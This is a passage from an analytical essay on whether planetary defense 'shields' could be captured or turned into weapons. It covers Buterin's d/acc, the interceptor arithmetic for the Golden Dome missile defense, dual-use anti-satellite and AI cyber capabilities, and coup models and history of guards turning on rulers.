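Switching on the shields creates another danger, first-strike instability. If the designs are ready in advance, one party may be able to deploy its shield first and stop the others from deploying theirs. Even a government that wanted no conflict might then strike first for fear that someone else would. The Foresight Institute writes that it has "no simple answer" to this problem.

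The paper also acknowledges a "great fear that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover". It still argues for trying to build one, because it expects automated surveillance and enforcement to arrive anyway, probably without internal controls. Drexler and Bostrom accepted the risks of their own proposals for much the same reason. Someone who doubted that prediction would have a better case for waiting.

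The Foresight Institute has modest hopes for how long the arrangement would last. The Peace of Westphalia of 1648 kept dozens of military powers in balance for a long time but eventually collapsed. The institute would be content to pass the problem on to later generations, as long as those generations did not inherit a dictatorship.

### Watching the watchers

David Brin, a science fiction writer, would counter hidden misuse with much more transparency. According to the Foresight Institute's summary of his book *The Transparent Society*, cameras will eventually be cheap and as small as mosquitoes, so nobody will be able to stop the powerful from watching everyone else. Brin argues that the only remedy is for everyone else to watch the powerful too. He would give everyone access to all information about what happens in public places, including what the police and other officials do there.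 This reciprocal transparency is also called "sousveillance", or watching from below.

Operators cannot leak or sell recordings that anybody can already see. They would also have more trouble conspiring. If thousands of strangers could watch the general's officers gather at the control center on a holiday weekend, some might ask why they were there.

The Foresight Institute worries that this would take away much of people's privacy and make them easier to extort. It also doubts that equal access would give people equal power, because analyzing recordings is expensive. A government with huge data centers would learn much more from the same footage than a citizen with a laptop, and over time that advantage might upset the balance between them.

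Encrypted monitoring protects ordinary people but makes it harder to check the operators, while Brin's plan exposes both. A compromise would keep most people's data encrypted and apply Brin's rule to anyone who controls a weapon. The proposed recorders on armed machines are a step in this direction, but a twenty-year delay would be too long to help stop a coup.

### Mutual restraint

In *Bounding Power*, Daniel Deudney offers a broader theory of how armed powers can check one another. He describes an order called "negarchy", in which the parties restrain one another, as an alternative to the usual choice between anarchy, where nobody has authority over states, and hierarchy, where states obey a superior. Negarchy is meant to protect people from attack by other states and from despotism at home.

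Inoguchi (2008), reviewing *Bounding Power*, writes that Deudney thinks security depends on restraints on violence. Some are physical, such as a mountain range or the absence of advanced weapons. Where those are missing, people have to create restraints themselves. As technology makes distance matter less, they have to do so over larger areas.

His historical example, in *The Philadelphian system* (2009), is the American Union from 1787 to 1861, when the states shared a federal government but kept much of their own power. It shows that mutual restraint can work among armed and partly independent governments. But that arrangement lasted only 74 years and ended in civil war. A set of overlapping shields might have to last much longer, and its weapons would make a breakdown far worse.

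Deudney also thinks security now requires a world government, though one whose members restrain each other, a conclusion Hanson and Caplan would dislike. In his scheme, separate shields with no common institution would be closer to anarchy. Their owners would need at least a standing agreement about when to combine against one of their own, and somebody to interpret it. Inoguchi objects that Deudney's book does not explain how to reach such a government without the violence and hierarchy it is supposed to prevent.

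### Protection without an enforcer

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, would rather reduce the need for powerful shields. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) complained that too many plans to save the world involve giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping it uses that power wisely. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but thought its direction mattered as well as its speed.

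He called his alternative "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential. It means speeding up technologies that make defense easier than attack and that work without a central authority. His favorite example is Switzerland, where mountains deter invasion and have helped the country survive while leaving much power to its provinces and to referendums. He describes the open plains of Eurasia, which lacked this protection, as the opposite of a utopia of good government.

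Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, imagines how this might work against a pandemic in 2042. Filters already clean the air in most buildings. When a new virus appears, people download an update that lets their pocket air testers recognize it, and any modern medical facility can soon make a vaccine from public instructions. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay home if they are infected, which is enough to make the disease die out within two months.

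Nobody in this scenario has the power to seal a building. An air filter removes germs no matter who released them, and its owner cannot use it to blockade a neighbor's port. In the inequality from the first section, filters might have a lower *e*, meaning they remove less of the danger than a full shield would, but the expected harm from capture (*c* × *M*) would be close to zero.

Buterin argues that decentralization without better defense would be unstable. As long as attack is easier than defense, either a catastrophe will eventually happen or someone will offer to protect everyone and then stay in charge permanently. He also thinks central authorities are often a source of danger. He cites the possibility that government-funded research caused the Covid pandemic, and the World Health Organization's long failure to acknowledge that the disease spread through the air.

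Buterin grants that defensive technology does not work in all domains and that nobody wants to live in body armor. No filter would protect a city from Bostrom's imaginary bomb made of glass, metal and a battery. Against a danger like that, someone would still have to find and stop the attacker.

Buterin has also seen how hard it is for a decentralized group to act against harmful behavior. He advised Gitcoin Grants, a program in which Ethereum community members help decide which projects receive money. After a dispute over payments to Twitter influencers, he proposed letting people pay $1 to reduce a project's funding, an idea many participants hated. He concluded that groups find it much harder to punish than to reward, and that this is why even very democratic organizations often leave punishment to a central board. This is a problem for overlapping shields, whose owners would have to agree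 that one of them had become a threat.

Some AI safety researchers objected that superintelligent AI might arrive before the defenses were ready. In 2025 Buterin answered with a backup plan that does involve central control. If legal liability for AI companies was not enough, industrial AI chips could be built to stop working unless they received a signature every week from each of three international bodies. These bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two by withholding their signatures.

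The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could exempt their own army. This neutrality, like that of Drexler's orbiting missile defense, would make it hard to use the pause to dominate others, but not to coerce them. Because the chips need all three signatures, a faction that captured one of the three bodies could threaten to shut down everyone's AI, and the countries that relied least on AI would lose the least. Buterin calls the pause a stopgap because he expects that whatever a supercomputer can do, a laptop will be able to do about five years later.

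### What overlapping shields need in order to work

The shields' owners must have comparable strength. Suppose one of five owners has 40% of the total force and the others have 15% each. If the four weaker owners combine, they outmatch the strongest by 60 to 40. If one of them stays neutral, the margin falls to 45 to 40, and if two do, the remaining pair is outmatched by 40 to 30. Even if all five owners were equally strong, any three could combine to dominate the other two.

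The shields must also be independent, so that whatever defeats one does not defeat the rest. Suppose there are five, each with a 1-in-2,000 chance of being captured in a given year, and the others always undo a capture within a year. Somebody would capture one of them about once every 400 years, five times as often as with a single shield. But if domination required control of three, and the captures were unrelated, the chance of three in the same year would be about one in 800 million. If all five used the same software, and there were a 1-in-100,000 chance each year that someone found a flaw that opened them all, domination would be about 8,000 times as likely.

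Finally, defense has to be easier than attack. A would-be captor compares the gain from success, *G*, with the loss from failure, *L*. If *q* is the chance that the others notice and stop the attempt in time, trying is a bad bet only when

*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *G*

If the gain and the loss are equal, the owners of the other shields need to stop the captor more than half the time. If ruling the world is worth a hundred times what the captor stands to lose, they need to succeed more than 99% of the time. That might be possible if the captor needed months to overcome the other shields and the owners could see the attack coming. But Drexler feared that with replicators, being a single day behind could be fatal. The owners might spend that day deciding whether the attack was real.

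## Does the power to stop threats also work as a weapon?

Separate shields can keep one another in check only if none of them is a good weapon against the others. Some defenses, such as air filters, make very poor weapons. Others are dual use, meaning they can serve both protection and attack with little or no change. For example, a satellite that shoots down missiles might also shoot down a neighboring country's satellites.

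Four properties largely determine how easily a shield converts to attack:

- Speed: whether it can act before anyone else has time to object or respond.
- Selectivity: whether its operators can strike one target and spare the rest. A system that treats everybody alike is a poor tool for coercion, because it affects its owner too.
- Reach: how far it can act beyond the territory it protects.
- Resemblance: whether its targets look like ordinary objects. If a missile and a satellite launch look the same, a shield against one can stop the other, and the operator can call it a mistake.

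The sterilizing teams in the earlier plague example have all four properties. They arrive within an hour, seal one building at a time, and work in every city. An infected building also looks like any other. Two real projects, one in orbit and one in software, come close to having all four.

### From Star Wars to Golden Dome

A space-based interceptor is an orbiting weapon designed to hit a missile, usually while its engines are still burning. The US Air Force began studying the idea in 1961 under a program called BAMBI, which would have used hundreds of satellites, each with an infrared sensor and several small missiles. President Reagan revived the idea in March 1983, when he asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". This led to a research program called the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called "Star Wars".

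The officials in charge had a more complicated plan than the speech suggested, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a study for Congress. They hoped to develop defenses that cost less than the missiles needed to overwhelm them, and then to reach an agreement with the Soviet Union under which both countries would deploy defenses while cutting their arsenals. If the talks failed, the officials intended to go ahead without the Soviets.

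By about 1990 the leading design was Brilliant Pebbles, a swarm of small interceptors that could each detect a launch without help from other satellites. The first phase called for 4,600 of them. The government canceled the project in 1993. *Les fausses promesses du Golden Dome* (Wohrer and Fayet, 2026) attributes the cancellation to rising costs, immature technology and above all the collapse of the Soviet Union. In the following decade the Missile Defense Agency designed a research satellite that would fire a small projectile at a warhead. The agency dropped the projectile after critics called it a stepping stone to weapons in space.

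President Trump ordered the present program, Golden Dome, in January 2025. Earlier American homeland defenses were meant for small attacks, such as one from North Korea, but the order also covers missiles from Russia and China. Launching satellites has become much cheaper since the 1990s, and SpaceX already operates more than 10,000 in its Starlink internet network.

### How many interceptors it takes

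Stein and colleagues, writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, estimated the size of such a system with a simple model from 1990. An interceptor has to reach the missile before its engines burn out, so the distance it can cover is

*reach* = (*burn time* − *release time*) × *interceptor speed*

Release time is the delay between the missile's launch and the interceptor's, including the time taken to decide to fire. Russia's Topol missile burns for 186 seconds, so a release time of 30 seconds leaves the interceptor 156 seconds to reach it before the burn ends. At 4 kilometers per second, the interceptor can reach a missile 624 kilometers away.

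Satellites in low orbit cannot hover over one place. A circle with a radius of 624 kilometers covers about 1/417 of the Earth's surface, so if interceptors were spread evenly around the world, only about one in 417 would be in range at any moment. Stopping ten missiles from the same base would take about 4,200 interceptors, even if none missed.

The number of interceptors needed rises steeply as their reach shrinks, because halving an interceptor's reach quarters the area it can cover. Stein and colleagues imagined four North Korean missiles that burn for only 100 seconds. With the same 30-second release time, each interceptor can reach just 280 kilometers, and the system needs more than 5,000 of them. The same arithmetic gives about 9,100 interceptors for a release time of 45 seconds and about 3,800 for 15 seconds.

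Cutting 30 seconds from the decision time would therefore reduce the number of satellites needed by about 5,300. Even at $1.3 million each, which Stein and colleagues consider unrealistically low, those satellites would cost $7 billion before launch costs. This is a strong financial reason to choose the 15-second version, despite the danger to peaceful space launches. Stein and colleagues think the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates costs for Congress, assumed a release time of about 15 seconds. If they are right, a system that gave its commanders more time to decide would cost more than the official estimate.

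Other estimates are also in the thousands. Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* gives two. The highest is in Ayala Arboleda and Sooi (2026), *Golden Dome for America and its Impact on Nuclear Strategic Stability*, a report on a series of expert webinars.

| Source of the estimate | Attack | Interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Todd Harrison, American Enterprise Institute, in Scientific American | One missile from anywhere, with two shots at it | 1,900 |
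| Stein and colleagues | Four fast-burning North Korean missiles | More than 5,000 |
| Congressional Budget Office, in Scientific American | Ten missiles launched almost together | 7,800 |
| Ayala Arboleda and Sooi | Ten solid-fuel missiles from North Korea | 40,000 |

Stein and colleagues estimate an initial cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, depending on the threat. The satellites would last about five years, so the government would have to replace about a fifth of them every year. The Pentagon expects all of Golden Dome to cost $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that it would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years, with 60% going to space-based interceptors.

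### Why a missile shield can also hit satellites

A satellite is usually an easier target than a missile. It follows a predictable path for months or years, so an attacker can track it, choose a convenient moment and try again after a miss. A missile's engines, by contrast, burn for a few minutes at most.

In February 2008, a US Navy ship destroyed an American reconnaissance satellite that had failed after launch and was falling toward the Earth. The government said the fuel on board could harm people. The ship used an SM-3, an interceptor built to hit missiles, after engineers had modified the software. Peace, in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, counts this among five demonstrations since 2007 of weapons that can reach satellites from the Earth. China carried out two of the others, and India and Russia one each. The American operation may have protected people on the ground,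 but it also showed other governments that the Navy's missile defenses could destroy a satellite.

Wohrer and Fayet point out that interceptors in orbit would have the same ability without any modification. The Office of Technology Assessment published a companion study by Karas, Callaham and colleagues (1985), *Anti-Satellite Weapons, Countermeasures, and Arms Control*, because the two subjects involved the same or similar technologies. Its glossary defines a "defensive satellite" as an anti-satellite weapon for destroying other anti-satellite weapons. Such a satellite differs from other anti-satellite weapons in its owner's intentions, which other countries cannot see.

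Lasers may be even easier to turn into weapons. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, an orbiting laser with a tenth of the power needed to destroy a missile would be more than enough to disable satellites. A laser defense that can't stop missiles might therefore still work as a weapon against satellites.

The problem is worse because space rockets can resemble nuclear missiles. Russia's Dnepr space rocket uses the first two stages of the SS-18 nuclear missile and launches from the same silos. FPRI's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025) notes more generally that a rocket that launches satellites can also deliver nuclear weapons. A sensor that detects only the flame may not be able to distinguish a space rocket from a missile, and an operator who wanted to stop a satellite launch could claim to have seen a missile.

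People also mistake ordinary satellites for weapons. Ayala Arboleda and Sooi report that influential Chinese space experts ran a simulation in which the United States used Starlink to intercept hundreds of Chinese missiles. Most foreign experts dismissed the analysis, but a government that believed it would have reason to treat an internet network as a military target.

### Could the first constellation close off space?

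Dolman wanted the United States to use orbital weapons to decide who else could launch satellites, and some Americans still recommend something similar. The Hoover Institution's article argues that the only practical way to protect satellites from rockets is to control other countries' access to space. It compares this to the Second World War, when the Allies issued certificates to ships whose cargoes they approved and could sink ships that sailed without one. The venture capital firm a16z also lists stopping enemy launches as a priority in a space war, while noting that many of the rockets are commercial. A country enforcing a blockade would have few organizations to watch, since only 14, four of them American and six Chinese, successfully launched more than one orbital rocket in 2025.

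A blockade might need far fewer interceptors than a missile shield, because rockets carrying satellites burn for longer. If a rocket takes 500 seconds to reach orbit, then by the formula above, an interceptor with a 30-second release time could reach it from 1,880 kilometers away. That is almost seven times as far as in the North Korean example, so the interceptor would cover an area 45 times as large. A constellation just large enough to keep four interceptors within range of the North Korean missiles would have about 180 within range of the rocket.

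Orbital mechanics would also prevent the United States from building this constellation to cover North Korea alone, whatever its designers wanted. The interceptors would circle the Earth, covering every longitude up to about 43 degrees north and south. That band contains all of China's main launch sites, as well as India's sites and Europe's in French Guiana.

A major power could resist a blockade by shooting at the interceptors from the ground. One American laboratory estimated in 1990 that this would cost about a fortieth as much as the interceptors. Stein and colleagues think the weapons Russia and China have built are much more expensive than that estimate assumed. They also suggest that China could launch cheap research rockets that imitate missiles, to make the constellation waste its interceptors. Destroying a great power's rocket might also start a war.

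A smaller country with one launch site and no anti-satellite weapons would have few such options, so the first constellation would be better at keeping weak countries out of space than at subduing a strong one. That would not be world domination, but it would give one government a veto over everyone else's weather, navigation and communications satellites.

### China's test

The first constellation might not be American. In October 2026 a Chinese satellite called Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources. It is the first publicly known test of its kind. The sources did not establish whether the projectile hit anything.

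The independent evidence is thin. *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026) quotes LeoLabs, a satellite-tracking company, as saying that Shiyan-33 had shown "minor indications of potentially anomalous behaviour" on September 2 and October 27. LeoLabs did not have enough data to link them to a weapons test. Other observers noticed that the satellite's path matched a reported missile launch from Taiyuan on October 31, but *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* (Trevithick, 2026) notes that nobody has confirmed a connection. The Pentagon said it was aware of the test, which it said underlined China's development of weapons that threaten American national security, but it did not confirm any details.

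Reuters' first story, three days earlier, had described the same weapon as able to attack another satellite. Both descriptions could be accurate, since one of the sources called the weapon a "system of many targets". American officials reportedly see it as a threat to their satellites. Chinese state media had said that Shiyan-33's mission was to conduct scientific experiments on the space environment.

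Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, told Reuters that China has "a long ways to go" before it is "holding the whole planet hostage from getting off Earth". She expects that to take thousands of interceptors, for the same reasons that apply to Golden Dome. The blockade arithmetic suggests that fewer might be enough to stop launches one at a time, but China is known to have tested only one armed satellite of this type. If China and the United States both build constellations, their rival interceptors will share the same orbits and could collide.

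### The case for building it anyway

Supporters of space-based interceptors argue that no other system can stop missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China while their engines are burning. A missile is easiest to see and hit during this phase, before it releases warheads and decoys, but interceptors on land or at sea would have to be close to the launch site to reach it in time. In TWZ's *Putting Missile Interceptors In Space Critical To Defending U.S. Citizens* (2025), General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, said he wanted the interceptors to work as far from the homeland as possible.

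They also reply that space already contains weapons. Tom Karako, a missile defense specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Wohrer and Fayet that asking whether Golden Dome might put weapons in space was like asking about the chance of rain during a thunderstorm. Karako is right that the danger predates Golden Dome, since China and Russia can already attack American satellites. But a large constellation could shoot down rockets climbing from launch sites around the world, which existing anti-satellite weapons cannot do.

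A missile shield can support an attack by working as intended. Suppose a country has 400 nuclear missiles and its rival's shield can stop 40. The shield would be almost useless against all 400. But if the rival struck first and destroyed 90% of them, the shield could stop the 40 that remained. Ayala Arboleda and Sooi report that Russia and China fear this kind of attack from the United States and may respond by building more missiles. The fear does not depend on whether the United States plans such an attack, and limiting the shield to stopping missiles would not remove that fear.

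American officials have become less certain about the interceptors. Trump's order said the system "shall" include them. In April 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told Congress that "we will not produce it" if interception from space proved unaffordable or impossible to expand, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026). Later that month, the Space Force chose 12 companies to compete for up to $3.2 billion.

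Those companies have passed a first round of ground tests and will begin flight tests in 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). By 2028, Guetlein plans to finish a first stage that would connect existing defenses to protect against small attacks and surprise strikes on the country's leaders. A second stage with newer technology would follow by 2035.

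Funding is less certain. The Pentagon asked for about $17.5 billion for 2027, nearly all of it through a special budget bill that Congress may not pass. In November, Senate appropriators proposed about $9.8 billion instead and demanded an independent cost estimate, as Minadeo (2026) reported in *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*. The Pentagon has refused to brief the Congressional Budget Office on the design, which makes it hard for outsiders to estimate the system's cost or judge what else it could do.

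The United States has already used Golden Dome to justify pressuring another country. In January 2026, Trump cited the system's needs as a reason for trying to take over Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. Wohrer and Fayet explain that a 1951 agreement already lets the United States build and improve military sites there, and that satellites would make Greenland's radar less important. Trump could apply this pressure without having the interceptors, simply by claiming that the shield needed the territory.

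### Finding flaws in software

Software defense is dual use because defenders and attackers need the same two skills, finding flaws and showing that they can be exploited. Engineers can't repair a flaw that would let intruders into a computer system until somebody finds it. They often also have to show that an intruder could exploit it, so that they know which repairs are urgent.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations so that defenders would have a head start in securing their software. Joy had eventually recommended giving defenders a head start on dangerous technologies in general.

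*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less clear how much the model improved the practical work of finding flaws, so the evidence was stronger for the skill that attackers need most. Defenders can use that skill too, but only if they then repair the flaws.

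Software defense has all four properties to a high degree. An intruder can use a flaw within seconds, while owners of vulnerable computers may take weeks to install a patch. The intruder can target only one ministry or company. The same program may run in hospitals, banks and armies worldwide, so its flaws give access to all of them. An engineer testing a system for weaknesses may look exactly like an intruder.

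Anthropic, a private company, chose who would receive the model. There are good arguments for letting the developer decide, since it knew the model best and an international agreement would have taken too long. But the choice affected people who had no say in it. Suppose a bank in the program found a flaw in software that a thousand other banks used. All of them would benefit if it told the software's maker. But if it quietly protected only its own computers, the other banks would remain exposed, and it would know how to break into them.

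A government could do the same with its enemies' systems, and would have reason to pressure any company that decides who gets such a model. While the restriction lasted, Anthropic was somewhat like a single guardian, though it had much less power than a shield's owner would.

The limit on who could use the model did not last long. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic was now restricting what people could ask the model to do instead of who could use it. This is fairer to people outside the original group, but the safeguards have to separate requests for defense from requests for attack, even though the two can be identical.

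Software defense has one advantage over interceptors, because once everyone has installed a repair, nobody can attack through that flaw, including the people who found it. An interceptor that has protected a country for five years can still shoot down a satellite. The danger in software comes mainly from flaws that someone has found but not yet disclosed, so requiring finders to report each one to the software's maker within a fixed time would keep the number of such flaws small.

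### Designs that convert least

A designer can make a shield harder to turn by removing any of the four properties, but each removal also gives up some protection.

| Design | What limits its use as a weapon | What its operator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Air filters | They protect everyone in the room alike | Almost nothing |
| Short-range interceptors near the territory they protect | Reach | Shoot down aircraft and missiles nearby |
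| Orbital defense that fires only at mass launches | Selectivity | Little, unless someone changes the firing rules |
| Software defense that discloses every flaw | Each repair closes a way in | Use a flaw before others install the repair |
| Space-based interceptors under a commander's control | Numbers and cost | Destroy satellites, stop launches, support a first strike |
| A secret stock of software flaws | Very little | Break into chosen systems anywhere |

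For missile defense, giving up the ability to single out targets looks like the best tradeoff. The orbital defense Drexler imagined would fire only at mass missile launches, from any side, so it could not target one country's satellite launch. It also could not easily support a first strike, because it would shoot down the attacker's own missiles. However, it would let a single missile through.

Asteroid deflection is slow, which gives other countries time to notice if someone misuses it. Some other dangers require a faster and more selective defense. Stopping someone who is building a plague in a basement, before they release it, would require a system that can quickly single out one target among billions and reach it wherever it is.

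It also matters whether a system's limits are physical or set by software. An interceptor that cannot leave the atmosphere cannot hit a satellite, whoever controls it. An orbital defense whose software ignores single launches could start shooting at them after an update, and people who had captured it would presumably install one. In 2008, a software change was enough to let a missile interceptor be used against a satellite.

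By this standard, the first stage of Golden Dome would be much harder to misuse than a constellation of interceptors. Ships and ground bases can hit some satellites in low orbit, but they cannot stop launches from deep inside another country. They also cannot stop missiles launched from there while the engines are still burning, which is why the Pentagon is still paying for the orbiting interceptors.

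## Do protective forces turn on those they guard?

An interceptor in orbit threatens other countries only if somebody orders it to fire on them, so much of the danger depends on the people who run the system. Rulers have long faced the same problem with their armies and bodyguards, because a force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. A ruler can build a strong force and risk a coup, or keep it weak and risk losing to an enemy.

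### Buying loyalty

Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, modelled the dilemma as a game between a civilian government and its army. The government sets the army's size and pay, and the army decides whether to seize power. The game has two rounds, so soldiers care about future as well as present pay.

The government can prevent a coup by paying soldiers an efficiency wage, which here means enough that they would rather keep their jobs than gamble on a takeover. Suppose seizing power would be worth 100 to them, an attempt would succeed half the time, and failure would leave them with nothing. They will stay loyal if their jobs are worth more than 50 to them.

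Officers also have to believe that their pay will continue. If politicians are fighting over public spending, officers may expect a later budget to cut the value of their jobs to 30. The government's best choice is then a smaller army with a less than 30% chance of carrying out a successful coup. This avoids the coup but weakens defense.

The promise of good pay to a planetary defense force would have to hold through every budget crisis for as long as the system existed. Shrinking the force is also a worse option for planetary defense than for an army, because a single gap can defeat the whole system.

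### When a common enemy keeps the guards loyal

In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) point out that the government in Besley and Robinson's game always avoids a coup, so the game cannot explain why coups happen. They also argue that the dilemma is less general than it looks, because a coup does not remove the enemy. When Mali's army overthrew the president in March 2012, during a Tuareg rebellion, the new rulers still had to deal with the rebels.

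Their game has a ruler and a general. The ruler chooses how competent the general will be and which social group he will come from, and gives him troops and weapons. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup. Finally an enemy attacks, and whoever is in charge has to survive. Ruling is worth 1 to the general, while death or prison is worth 0. He attempts a coup only if

*s* × (*w* − *b*) > *c*

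where *s* is the chance that his army defeats the enemy, *w* is the chance that the coup succeeds, *b* is what a loyal general's position is worth to him, and *c* is the cost of making the attempt.

McMahon and Slantchev set *b* at 0.25 and *c* at 0.30 for their charts. Suppose the army is four times as strong as the ruler's own guards, which in their game gives a coup an 80% chance of success. If the enemy is a quarter as strong as the army, the general also has an 80% chance of defeating it. The left-hand side is then 0.8 × 0.55, or 0.44, so he attempts the coup. If the enemy is as strong as the army, his chance of defeating it falls to 50% and the left-hand side to 0.275, so he stays loyal.

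A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can therefore always avoid a coup. When the enemy is too weak to keep the general in line, she withholds some weapons from him. Muammar Gaddafi, who faced only moderate foreign threats for most of his 42 years in power, deliberately kept Libya's army weak. Saddam Hussein loosened his controls on Iraq's army while it was fighting for survival against Iran.

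In McMahon and Slantchev's account, the risk of a coup arises when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who expects a weak enemy gives the general few resources, which prevents a coup but may lose the war if she is wrong. A ruler who expects a strong enemy gives him many, and if the enemy turns out to be weak, he uses them against her. Coups therefore come from mistakes about the danger rather than from the danger itself. McMahon and Slantchev expect the ruler's and the general's estimates to differ most during long periods of peace. In support, they cite two studies that found coups less likely during wars and international crises.

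That is discouraging for planetary defense. A defense system against engineered plagues might go decades without facing a real attack. Its operators would also control the sensors, so they would know better than anyone else how small the threat was.

A very strong shield also removes the general's reason to stay loyal. If it would almost certainly defeat both the enemy and its own government, *s* and *w* are close to 1, and the general attempts a coup whenever *b* + *c* is less than 1. McMahon and Slantchev assume that *b* + *c* is less than 1 for every general. Holding back weapons would restore his loyalty but make the shield less likely to work.

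The ruler can also raise *b* by choosing generals from the groups that benefit most from the existing order. For example, South Africa under apartheid allowed only whites to serve in combat roles. This made the government safer but also made the army more dangerous to everybody else. McMahon and Slantchev's game is about the ruler's safety, but officers perfectly loyal to one government could still use a shield to dominate the rest of the world.

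### Guards who watch one another

Besley and Robinson took their title from the Roman poet Juvenal, who mocked husbands for posting guards over their wives by asking who would guard the guards themselves. Hurwicz (2007) took the question more seriously in his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, since the chain never ends if every guard needs another guard.

Hurwicz thought the chain of guardians could end in several ways. Sometimes a physical device can enforce a rule, like the spikes that slash the tires of drivers who leave a parking lot by the wrong exit. Some people, whom he called "intervenors", are honest by conviction and have enough power or standing to stop others from cheating. Voters can also act as the top level of guardians, since they can remove officials who fail to control the police.

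He also described a circle of three guards. The first watches a treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. This arrangement needs no fourth guard if being watched keeps each of them honest. But if all three agree to divide the treasure, nobody is left to report them.

Self-interest can break up such an agreement. Hurwicz tells of an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Senior judicial officials set up a sting operation that led to arrests and advanced the officials' careers. Their ambition did some good because people outside the ring could reward them. If everyone who could promote or punish a shield's officers were in the plot, an ambitious officer would do better by joining it.

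Hurwicz also warned against assuming that well-designed rules enforce themselves. Economists often check only that nobody can gain by making a different legal move, but people also consider illegal ones. A planetary defense charter could give every member good reason to vote honestly and still fail if one member could gain more by arresting the others. Many rulers have set up rival forces to make such power grabs harder, a practice called counterbalancing.

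### What palace guards have done

Rome's Praetorian Guard, which the emperor Augustus created as a permanent bodyguard, is the classic example of protectors who turned on those they guarded. In AD 41 some of its officers killed the emperor Caligula. Guardsmen then proclaimed his uncle Claudius emperor, and he paid each of them 15,000 sesterces. In 193 they killed Pertinax after less than three months of his reign and auctioned the throne to a rich senator named Didius Julianus. Julianus ruled for about nine weeks before Septimius Severus, a frontier army commander, marched on Rome and replaced the guardsmen with his own soldiers. The emperor Constantine abolished the guard in 312, after some 340 years in which its members or commanders had helped kill about ten emperors.

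In 2023, the presidential guards of Niger and Gabon turned on their presidents within five weeks of each other. In July, Niger's guard, under General Abdourahamane Tchiani, detained President Mohamed Bazoum, who was reportedly about to dismiss Tchiani. The army's commanders then backed the guard, saying they wanted to avoid bloodshed. In August, General Brice Oligui Nguema, who commanded Gabon's Republican Guard, overthrew President Ali Bongo just after officials had declared Bongo the winner of an election. Oligui Nguema stayed in power, and voters elected him president in April 2025 (NPR, 2025).

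Guinea-Bissau is the clearest recent candidate, although people dispute what happened there. In November 2025, the day before election results were due, officers announced that they had taken "total control". Their spokesman, N'Canha, had headed the presidential guard, according to the Washington Examiner's *Military officers in Guinea-Bissau say they seized 'total control'*. The German broadcaster DW reported that the new leader, General Horta N'Ta, had once been chief of staff of the president's personal guard. But Nigeria's former president Goodluck Jonathan, who was there observing the election, told reporters it was "a ceremonial coup conducted by the head of state himself". He found it odd that soldiers would let a president they had just deposed talk to the press, according to ADF, a magazine on African security. If Jonathan was right, the guard was still obeying the president.

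In August 2026, soldiers in Niger who were angry about jihadist attacks fought for control of the capital's air base and tried to enter the presidential palace. The presidential guard pushed them back from the palace, according to a security source in Ehigiator's *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (2026). The mutineers outnumbered the guard at the air base and held out for hours until Russian troops helped dislodge them, according to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026). Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) cautions that the public evidence does not yet show an organized attempt to take power.

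The guard that removed an elected president in 2023 saved Tchiani, its former commander, three years later. It seems to have been loyal to him throughout, rather than to the office it was supposed to protect.

Guards can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime, and so have little reason to fight for the old one. In Madagascar in October 2025, an army unit publicly sided with protesters demanding the president's resignation and then seized power, according to JURIST's *Madagascar military unit seizes power after weeks of political turmoil*. The crew of a planetary defense system might stand aside during an attack if the attacker promised to keep them on.

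### How often guards turn

The Praetorian Guard's auction of the Roman Empire is better remembered than the decades of loyal service other guards gave, so datasets of coups give a better idea of the risk than famous cases do. Powell and Thyne (2011) counted 457 coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Timoneda, in work on failed coups, notes that about half of the attempts in another dataset, Colpus, also failed. McMahon and Slantchev cite figures showing that coups accounted for nearly 9% of all changes of leader from 1919 to 2004.

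These datasets count coup attempts but not the years without one, so the rate of loyalty can only be estimated. If there were 140 countries on average between 1950 and 2010, Powell and Thyne's figures imply one attempt per country every 19 years and one success every 38. Armies and guards together therefore stayed loyal in about 95% of those years. Rome's guard had a similar record, with one emperor murdered every 34 years.

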